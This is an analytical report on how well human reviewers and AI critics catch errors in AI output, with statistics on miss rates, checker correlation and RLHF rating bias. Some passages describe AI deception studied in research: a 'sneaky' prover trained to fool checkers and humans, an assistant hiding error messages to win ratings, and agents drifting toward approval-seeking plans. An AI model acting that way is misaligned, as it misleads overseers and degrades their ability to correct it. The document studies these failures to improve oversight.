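Scientific American describes a Lancaster University experiment in which people classified images with the help of advice that was right only half the time. When they believed the advice came from AI, those who liked AI did worse than those who didn't. Attitudes to AI made no difference when they believed the advice came from people. This suggests that enthusiasm for AI affects how much people trust AI in particular, but the experiment again favoured doubters because half the advice was wrong.

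Enjoying hard thinking may be a better sign of a good reviewer than disliking AI. When Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire about this trait, the upper half found the right ingredient in 67% of meals and the lower half in 44%. The upper half also gained more from the forcing designs. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 1,000 students in Beijing, where a general willingness to think hard was strongly linked to scepticism about ChatGPT's answers.

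None of these studies selected reviewers with a questionnaire and then measured whether fewer errors got through. An employer can test candidates more directly by giving them a mix of sound drafts and drafts with planted errors. Selection also shrinks the pool of reviewers, and a clinic with six physicians may have nobody to spare.

### Warnings and fabricated court citations

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. Scientific American reports that students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

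Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. "Our findings suggest that awareness alone isn't enough," wrote Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers. The result covers how often students checked, but not how many errors they caught. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, people usually checked the code, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defect.

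Lawyers who cite invented cases have had plenty of warning. Language models sometimes make up court decisions, with names and references, and lawyers have copied them into filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI errors. Scientific American reported in 2026 that the database listed more than 1,400 cases from three years, and that courts were adding about 350 to 400 a quarter.

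In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited many cases that did not exist. After learning that one filing contained an invented case, he promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as one justice put it.

An invented case is one of the easiest errors to expose, because anyone can search a legal database and fail to find it, without making any judgement about the law. Reviewers miss it because a normal-looking reference gives them no reason to search. The Alabama lawyer did have a reason, and also faced a penalty, so neither suspicion nor self-interest guarantees even a quick check.

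We can't tell from the database how common this is. It counts rulings, so it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, and it includes people who represented themselves. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and had sound citations because a lawyer checked them. The cases suggest that a quick check should be a fixed step that someone completes for every citation, whether or not it looks suspicious. The work then grows with the number of citations, which makes it an obvious job for software.

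### Breaks, rotation and fewer requests

Shorter sessions and rotation are meant to counter the decline in attention. The best evidence for them is old and comes from a very different task. People who watched Mackworth's clock recovered fully after a half-hour break, and switching tasks might give a reviewer similar relief. But breaks may do little for radiologists who read mammograms in clinics. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that these radiologists may not show the decline, perhaps because the work matters to them.

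The closest evidence on AI output is Anthropic's test of permission requests from a coding agent, in which people stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Anthropic did not assign people to short or long sessions, give them breaks or rotate them between tasks, so we can't tell from this test whether any of these changes would help. Even if a limit on session length kept everyone stopping dangerous commands at the early rate, most of those commands would still get through.

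Forcing people to slow down is not a good substitute for rest. Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed to reduce the share of rare targets people miss, including making people wait before answering, showing half of each display at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not looked at. Filming people improved detection in general, but they still did worse when targets were rare.

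The effect of rarity did disappear when people were told to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. In a clinic, that would mean asking the physician to name the most doubtful claim in every draft. But the effect came back when other researchers added a second step, asking whether the chosen item really was a target. Naming a doubtful claim might still prompt a physician to open the chart, which would be worth testing.

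Reviewing fewer drafts may help by leaving more time for each one. If the clinic exempts drafts that are almost certainly fine, it may also help by raising the real base rate of errors among the rest. Planting errors raises only the apparent base rate, and it adds work.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and the clinic sends 800 routine ones, such as appointment reminders, without review. If one error is among those 800, the other 200 drafts contain nine, an error rate of 4.5%. The reviewer with d′ = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would catch two or three errors instead of one, and would have five times as long for each draft. If the extra time let them check the chart, their sensitivity could rise too.

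The drawback is that one error goes out unreviewed. The approach works only if the clinic can reliably identify safe drafts by something other than how good they look, because skipping the most polished drafts would exempt the most plausible errors from review. In this example, a second unreviewed error would cancel much of the gain.

### The changes compared

| Change | What it targets | Evidence on catches and false alarms | Main cost |
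| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planting errors | Rarity, lack of feedback | More catches in most search tasks; more false alarms when right and wrong look alike; little help with errors unlike the planted ones | Extra reading, and a safeguard for planted errors that reviewers miss |
| Second reader | One person's oversights | More catches than the average reader, sometimes no more than the better one; false alarms depend on how verdicts combine | Up to twice the labour |
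| Splitting error types between readers | Too many things to look for | Fewer misses in one search study | Errors that fit neither reader's task |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Deference | Mixed: a gain on wrong advice when pooled with two other designs, no gain for heart sounds | Time, and more rejections of correct advice |
| Flagging without having to correct | The effort of objecting | More catches and more false alarms in a test with 2,784 people | Someone else has to make the corrections |
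| General accuracy bonus | Effort | No consistent effect | Money |
| Higher rewards for rare catches | Strict criterion | Mixed results in search tasks | Money, planted errors to base it on, probably more false alarms |
| Stressing what is at stake | Effort | Fewer misses and no clear rise in false alarms in one small study of students | Almost nothing |
| Choosing sceptical reviewers | Deference | More catches and more false alarms; no test of actual selection | A smaller pool of reviewers |
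| Warnings | Unawareness of errors | More checking of source summaries but not of mathematics; catches not reported | Almost nothing |
| Breaks and rotation | Falling attention | Full recovery in the clock test; may not apply to clinical work | More staff or slower replies |
| Fewer drafts to review | Rarity, habituation, lack of time | Promising by calculation only | Errors in the drafts that nobody reads |

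## Tools that help a reviewer check

A plausible error in a draft looks the same to reviewers who are better paid, better rested or more suspicious. A tool, however, can give them evidence that the draft doesn't contain, which could raise their sensitivity (d′) instead of just lowering their threshold for suspicion. Some tools point out passages that may be wrong when the reviewer would otherwise suspect nothing. Others help the reviewer check a suspicion faster. In mathematics and parts of software, a program can do the checking itself.

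### AI critics and the people who use them

An AI critic is a language model that reads an output and lists what seems to be wrong with it. In the worked case, a critic with access to the chart might write "this patient takes a blood thinner" next to the ibuprofen, and the physician could confirm that in seconds. Critics are promising because confirming a reported error usually takes less work than finding it.

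In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. In deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 50% more often with the critiques. Most of the critiques they submitted came directly from the model. The researchers also found signs that models can sometimes detect a flawed answer without pointing out the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap.

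In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, to describe subtle bugs that contractors had planted in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they lacked knowledge of particular code libraries.

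The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques covered more real problems but included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from the critic's list caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing false reports.

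### What critics catch in 2026

In 2025, Xi and colleagues tested models on their collection of planted errors. The best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper. Newer models have done much better on other collections, but the collections differ too much in difficulty to show exactly how much the models improved.

Several groups planted errors in research papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers. For *SciReview*, experts planted conceptual errors that look plausible in context, and the researchers used leading models to sort the errors into two levels of difficulty.

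The MathErrataBench test in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses mostly natural errors. The team took 200 mathematics preprints and looked for problems that the authors had corrected in later versions.

| Test | Errors | Best system | Systems pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight subjects | 71.6% (GPT-5.5) | 83.3% |
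| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 70.6% (a system combining several models) | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81.1% (GPT-5.5) | – |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% (GPT-5.5) | 93% |
| *SciReview* | Planted by experts | 62% (GPT-5.4) | – |
| *K2-Horizon* | 717 mostly natural, mathematics | 77.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | 90.0% |

The BMJ's peer reviewers caught about 30% of major planted errors. They read different papers for a different purpose, so the comparison is rough, but only a large bias could explain the whole gap.

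GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 most serious problems in the mathematics papers, but it found every known problem in only 46% of the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8% of the problems overall. Authors' corrections are a selective sample because they leave out errors that nobody has noticed.

The share of errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked three leading models in one sentence for a referee's report, the models caught 60.5%, 36.7% and 11.9% of the astrophysics errors. Detailed instructions on what to check raised the weakest model's rate to 37.3%. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a similar effect in two weaker models, which caught 12.1% of planted errors with an ordinary request and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Half of their reviews of text-only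 papers also described figures the models had never received. A clinic that buys an AI critic therefore knows little about its catch rate until it tests the critic with the clinic's own instructions and kinds of errors.

Critics share some of the weaknesses of human reviewers. In Litvak's test, no system found seven of the errors, and all seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure. This fits the earlier evidence that AI judges miss omissions most. In the mathematics papers, the average model found 50% of the problems in formal results but only 35% of the passages that overstated what the mathematics showed.

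### The cost of false flags

A critic can reach a high catch rate by flagging everything. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 planted errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per mathematics paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. On average, it found fewer than three of the known problems in each paper, so about 12 of its reports per paper matched no known problem. Some of those may be real problems that the authors never corrected.

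*SciReview* shows that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.4's score fell from 62% to 10% when a single false flag disqualified the whole review, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. That rule is stricter than most reviewers would need, since a person can discard a false flag, but the reversal means that a clinic ranking critics by catch rate alone could choose the wrong one.

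Zubeldia and colleagues found that, on copies of the papers without planted errors, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. The leading systems' flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models did nearly all of the judging, and a person checked only the detections in one paper.

People who use these tools notice the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues collected votes on 1,360 AI reviews from a public website. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and most complaints were about false flags and trivial points. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where survey respondents rated AI reviews as better than human ones at identifying technical errors but more likely to contain errors and dwell on minor issues. Nearly half agreed that the AI review had overlooked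 points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. These votes and survey answers are opinions and don't measure how many errors the tools catch.

False flags matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a critic catches 75% of wrong drafts and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Among 1,000 drafts with 10 errors, it flags seven or eight wrong drafts and 99 correct ones, so about 7% of its flags are right. If the physician opens the chart for every flagged draft, and the chart exposes 80% of the errors in those drafts, the physician catches six of the ten. That is nearly twice the catch rate of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, and the physician opens about 107 charts instead of 1,000. But if the false flags lead the physician to check only half of the flagged drafts, they catch about three errors.

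The benchmarks do not measure how people use a critic's list. A reviewer might read less carefully when the critic finds nothing, just as pilots in the flight simulator relied on a routine that usually worked. To find out, researchers would need to give physicians the same drafts with and without a current critic, and count both the errors they catch and the correct drafts they hold back.

### When the critic shares the author's blind spots

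If a model has learned the wrong safe dose for a drug, a critic built on the same model will probably accept that dose in a draft. A critic built on a different model may not help much either, because many models learn from similar text.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

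Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much such similarity matters. Suppose two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. The share of errors that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is what two unrelated checkers would miss together by chance. The second part is what they miss because they are alike. Across 15 openly available models, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. For a first checker that misses 30% of errors, the formula gives:

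| Second checker | Its miss rate | Correlation | Errors both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated to the first | 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Same family | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| Different family | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| Same family but more accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% |

Using a second checker from a different model family helps a little, and using a more accurate one helps more. Gorbett and colleagues found the same. Pairing models from different families changed the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one measurement method, and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. They studied short true-or-false claims and took the verdicts from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so the correlations may differ for critics that read whole documents.

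In tests on documents, AI systems also missed some of the same errors. The 11 systems in Litvak's test together missed seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them. Using a more accurate model mattered more than using several different ones in the mathematics test as well, where GPT-6 Astra alone found 555 problems and six openly available models together found 526.

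Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from its being a different model. Song also could not verify some of the records of Claude's reviews.

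A clinic choosing a second checker should first compare the candidates' measured catch rates, and prefer a different model family only when the candidates are about equally good. It should also be wary of treating agreement between two models as confirmation, because similar models can agree on a mistake.

### One explanation or two opposing arguments

An AI system can explain why an answer is right instead of listing errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation were about as accurate as those who read search results, and they were faster. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong.

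The researchers then showed people two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. This reduced the overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with search results. Adding the model's explanation to the search results did not help either.

The bell-curve model may explain why a second argument can help. A reviewer with d′ = 1 who judges equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with a threshold halfway between the two curves, is right 69% of the time. If a fluent explanation makes every answer, right or wrong, more convincing by one standard deviation, the reviewer misses 69% of the wrong answers and overall accuracy falls to 62%.

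If the reviewer instead compares arguments for two rival answers, fluency makes both more convincing and so cancels out. The reviewer then picks the right answer Φ(1/√2) of the time, or 76%. An advocate can also point to the exact step where the other side's argument fails, which would raise d′. The comparison works only if one of the two answers is right and the advocates are equally skilled. If the advocate for the wrong answer is more persuasive by one standard deviation, the reviewer does no better than chance.

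In an early study of debate, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people read arguments and counterarguments for two possible answers but did not answer more accurately.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who could not see the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. That 60% is a weak baseline, since almost any information about the story should help someone who can't read it. But people also did better with debate than with a single model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, which is a fairer comparison.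 The judges could also see which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, so the debaters could not simply invent evidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on real disputes, including claims about COVID-19. People again judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

In the clinic, one model could argue for sending the draft and another against it. The physician could easily verify the case against ibuprofen from the chart. But most drafts are fine, and the opposing model would still have to make its best case against them. In debate experiments, each side is usually right half the time, so the results don't show how many correct drafts a physician would hold back when only 1% are wrong.

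### Marking doubt

A system can also mark the parts of an answer that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that phrases such as "I am not sure" help people when they match the model's internal probability. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested such phrases in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) with 404 people who answered medical questions using an AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and answered the questions more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

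Highlights in AI output have to mark something the reviewer can use. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers work with AI-written code. Highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A model can give a low probability to a good variable name because another name would work equally well, and a high probability to a line that is wrong. Highlighting the words that programmers were most likely to change helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits.

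Highlighting the words a model is unsure about can't expose errors it is confident about, and leaving those errors unmarked may make them look safer. Highlighting also can't reveal omissions, because there is no text to mark.

### Linking to sources

A link to a source makes a suspicion easier to check. If the draft says that the patient takes no blood thinner, a link could open the medication list at the right line. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

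A link helps only if the source supports the claim and somebody opens it. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an AI reviewer that links each criticism of a paper to entries in a log of what it has read. An audit found that the entries supported 98.3% of the criticisms, but that only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper under review. A reader who checked a criticism only against the log would miss the unfaithful entries. The system also found only 27% of planted logical errors, so well-documented criticism can still miss most of the errors.

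AI reviewers don't always open sources either. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code access to the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never fetched them. Another system that had to read the cited papers caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. In machine learning, where the models seemed able to recall the literature without opening it, requiring the system to read the papers gave no advantage. This is a reason for a clinic to display the relevant line of the chart beside the draft instead of behind a link.

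### Writing that people can check

Long answers are easier to check when each step is short and follows from the one before. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write such solutions to school mathematics problems. Training only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to follow.

The method used a small model as the checker. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the checker accepted and, in a separate "sneaky" role, wrong solutions that fooled it. The checker then trained on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeated. This addresses the weakness of training for approval described earlier, because the checker keeps learning from the most convincing wrong answers.

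The researchers also had people judge solutions in limited time. As training progressed, people judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving them. A developer would release only the helpful model, but would need to know that it had not learned the sneaky model's behavior. The method also needs training problems with known answers, and it is uncertain how well it would carry over to advice on a sore knee.

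Splitting an answer into steps should help most with flawed inferences. If a draft put "the clotting test was in range" and "so ibuprofen adds no risk" on separate lines, the physician could at least see where the inference was made. They would still need the medical knowledge to recognize that it is wrong.

### When a program checks the whole argument

Formal proof is the most thorough form of step-by-step checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a precise language, and a program checks whether every step follows from the rules, so fluent wording has no effect on the result.

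In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that the exponent could never fall below some fixed fraction of n, and the refutation shows that it can. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

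Once Lean has accepted such a proof, a reviewer has to check that the formal definitions correctly describe 3-SAT, an algorithm and its running time, and that the theorem does contradict the hypothesis. This involves far less text than searching a long argument for one false step, but it still takes an expert.

For example, suppose the formal theorem measured running time against the length of the formula in bits, instead of the number of variables. Writing down n different variables takes roughly n × log n bits, so the length grows faster than n. Trying all 2ⁿ choices would then take less than exponential time in that length. Lean would correctly accept a proof of that theorem, but the theorem would be trivial and have no bearing on the hypothesis.

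One way to catch such mismatches is to write the formal statement twice and have a program test whether the two versions mean the same thing. Here too, both versions can be wrong in the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) examined formal descriptions that AI models had written of what a program should do. On one set of programming tasks, about 25% of pairs of wrong descriptions agreed when both were in the same formal language, compared with about 22% when they were in different languages. On another set, the figures were 10% and 6%. Agreement between two versions is therefore useful evidence, but someone still has to compare the statement with what its author meant.

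A formal proof also doesn't cover the prose around it, so a paper could contain a correct Lean proof and still mislead readers in its abstract. Of the 717 problems in the mathematics test, 131 were claims in the text that went further than the results supported.

Most work has no such checker because nobody can state precisely what would make the work correct. For example, whether a reply is safe for a patient with a sore knee depends on the patient's body, a chart that may be out of date, and a judgement about which warnings matter. Even in mathematics, as the K2 Team notes, most model-written work comes without a formal check, because someone first has to translate it into a formal language.

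Parts of the work can still be precise enough for a program to check, such as whether the drugs in a draft match the medication list. That check works even if the physician suspects nothing. Like any automatic filter, it leaves the errors it can't detect for the physician to find, such as a blood thinner that nobody entered in the chart or a missing question about whether the knee is swollen.

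## What realistic miss rates mean for oversight

To turn a miss rate into a number of errors, we need to know how many outputs people review and how many of those are wrong:

errors that get through = outputs × base rate × miss rate

If a software team's AI agents propose 1,000 code changes a week and 2% contain a serious defect, reviewers face 20 defects a week. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment failed to fix 61% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. Reviewers who did no better would let through about 12 a week, or more than 600 a year. Their review would still cut the share of approved changes with a serious defect from 2% to about 1.2%.

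If the team doubles its output, it can keep the number at 12 only by halving the defect rate or the miss rate. Halving the miss rate means raising the catch rate from 39% to about 70%, a bigger gain than most of the review designs described earlier have produced. If output grows tenfold, the same reviewers would have to catch 94% of defects without hurrying, despite having ten times as much to read.

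### What a clean review proves

Suppose the reviewers check n changes and flag none. As with the physician's 50 clean drafts, the chance of this is (1 − p × s)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n × p × s), where p is the share of changes with a defect and s is the catch rate. This falls to 5% when n × p × s is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is therefore

p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

| Catch rate | Upper bound after 1,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a bound of 0.1% |
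| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 39% | 0.8% | 7,700 |
| 30% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 6% | 60,000 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

If reviewers catch 30% of defects, a clean run of 1,000 changes is compatible with ten defects among them. The 5% row matches the rate at which testers stopped a coding agent's dangerous commands late in a session. The bound means that if the defect rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, not that the defect rate is 95% likely to be lower.

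The catch rate must also be measured on the kind of error in question. A team might catch 70% of planted logic slips but never notice a missing security check. Its 1,000 clean reviews would put an upper bound on the rate of logic slips but not on the rate of missing checks. An imprecise estimate of s also makes the bound imprecise. The reviewer from the first section who caught six of eight planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 97%, which puts the bound between 0.9% and 0.3%.

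### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But suppose 30% of the errors are invisible to both of them, perhaps because neither knows the code library involved. The other 10 points of each reviewer's misses come from the 70% of errors that they can see, so each misses one visible error in seven. Together they miss

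0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)² = 31%

| Reviewers | Errors all miss, if misses are unrelated | Errors all miss, if 30% are invisible to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 3% | 30% |

After two reviewers, about 31 of every 100 errors remain, and a third reviewer of the same kind would find only one of them. A different kind of check that exposed half of the invisible errors would find 15.

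The 30% is a fairly pessimistic assumption. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, students working alone caught 63% of errors and groups of three caught 83%, which fits this model if about 16% of errors were invisible to everyone. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 between AI models of the same family. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 40% of errors would both miss 25% of them. But the invisible share should be higher among errors that have already passed other checks.

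Two reviewers can also help estimate how many errors both have missed, using a method called capture-recapture that biologists developed for counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later sees what share of a second catch has marks. For errors, the share of the second reviewer's finds that the first also found serves as an estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewers find a and b errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

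a × b / m

Suppose two reviewers each find 60 of the 100 errors in a set of code changes. If their finds are unrelated, they share 36, and the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. Together they have found 84, so the method correctly gives 16 as the number remaining.

If neither reviewer can see 30 of the errors, their finds will overlap on about 51 of the other 70. The estimate is then 60 × 60 / 51, or about 70. They have found 69 between them, so they would conclude that one error remains when there are 31. The more blind spots they share, the more their finds overlap and the more thorough their review appears.

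The method's estimate is too high, rather than too low, when reviewers look for different things. For example, a pharmacist checking drugs and a physician checking for missing questions would find few of the same errors. A team can test its estimates against planted errors or bugs that users report later.

### Rating mistakes that do not average out

When people's ratings are used to train a model or rank it against others, every error they miss counts in the model's favour. Developers usually collect many ratings, which helps with some mistakes but not others. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and each has a 70% chance of choosing the correct one. A majority of 101 raters will almost always be right. But if the wrong answer is plausible enough that each rater has a 60% chance of preferring it, the majority will be wrong 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single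 rater.

Reward models behave similarly. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 90% of raters prefer the correct answer, it leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If coin flips replace a quarter of the ratings, the share falls to 80% and the lead to 1.4, so the correct answer still scores higher. But if 60% prefer the wrong answer, the wrong answer leads by 0.4, and collecting more ratings only makes that estimate more precise.

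*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data in which some of the original labels had been replaced with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, was 84% with the original labels, 80% when a quarter were random and 76% when half were. When all the labels were random, it was 53%, close to chance. When the labels were shifted systematically instead, accuracy stayed between 81% and 85%. Presumably such a shift affects good and bad answers alike, so an error that always goes in one direction is harmful only if it favours the wrong answers.

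Random mistakes can also do some harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels, and that training a language model on their scores amplifies the errors. It estimates that 4% of the labels are wrong in one public set of human ratings, 39% in another and 48% in a third. The last figure is doubtful, because labels chosen by coin flip would be wrong half the time. Some of the labels counted as wrong may reflect differences of taste.

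When reviewers approve plausible errors, their mistakes favour the wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists raters' preference for fluent wrong answers as a common source of error in their data and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and access to sources. Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment, described earlier, shows a possible effect of training on mistaken approvals.

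Developers often check ratings by seeing whether raters agree, but this can't reveal a mistake that most raters make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise this problem for raters who work under the same stressful conditions. If stress pushes them all towards the same kind of answer, their agreement makes the data look reliable. They propose ways to test for the effect but have not measured it.

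#### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also be wrong because they can't see everything the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and a user who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance the installation worked. The user would then score a failed installation 0 if the assistant shows the error, and 0.8 if it hides it.

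Lang and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited ratings, RLHF favours whatever looks best to raters given what they can see and what they believe. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. If the favoured behaviour isn't what would serve raters best, the resulting model must be making its results look better than they are, serving raters less well in order to make a good impression, or both. An assistant that fills its log with needless detail to look thorough is an example of the second.

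One remedy is to account for what raters can't see. If developers know what a rater will believe after seeing each log, they can sometimes work out what the rater actually wants, and doing so improved results in small proof-of-concept experiments. In other cases, several goals would produce exactly the same ratings, so developers can't find the right one by collecting more ratings.

Developers seldom know raters' beliefs, however. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Gong and Zhang proposed in 2020 to infer people's goals and mistaken beliefs together. But Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inferring both people's values and how they choose requires assumptions beyond the choices themselves. A rater who approves ibuprofen for the patient on a blood thinner may not know about the danger or may not care, but the rating is the same.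 Giving the rater the medication list is a simpler remedy than modelling what they don't know.

#### Effects on evaluation and later training

Missed errors can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose the first model makes 10 clumsy errors per 100 answers and the second makes 15 plausible ones. At the miss rates from the earlier example (16% for clumsy errors and 69% for plausible ones), raters would find about 8 errors from the first and 5 from the second, and would rank the worse model higher. Hiring more raters with the same miss rates would increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

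Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this could become a cycle. A tired user approves an agent's plan because it reads well, the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, and training moves the agent towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then have even less reason to look closely. They infer this possibility from other research and have not observed it directly. They argue that developers should use approvals for training only after auditing them against independent measures of how well people are checking, which planted errors could provide.

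### Where to spend limited attention

The team with 1,000 changes a week can also choose what its reviewers look at. Suppose it spreads 100 hours of review time evenly, so each change gets six minutes. If reviewers catch 30% of defects at that pace, they find 6 of the 20.

Suppose instead that they spend half an hour on each of 200 changes and catch 80% of the defects in them. If they choose the 200 at random, the sample contains about four defects and they find three. This stops fewer defects, but gives a fair estimate of how common defects are. One week's estimate is very rough, since finding three defects is consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 5.5%. After ten weeks, when they have found 32, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.8%.

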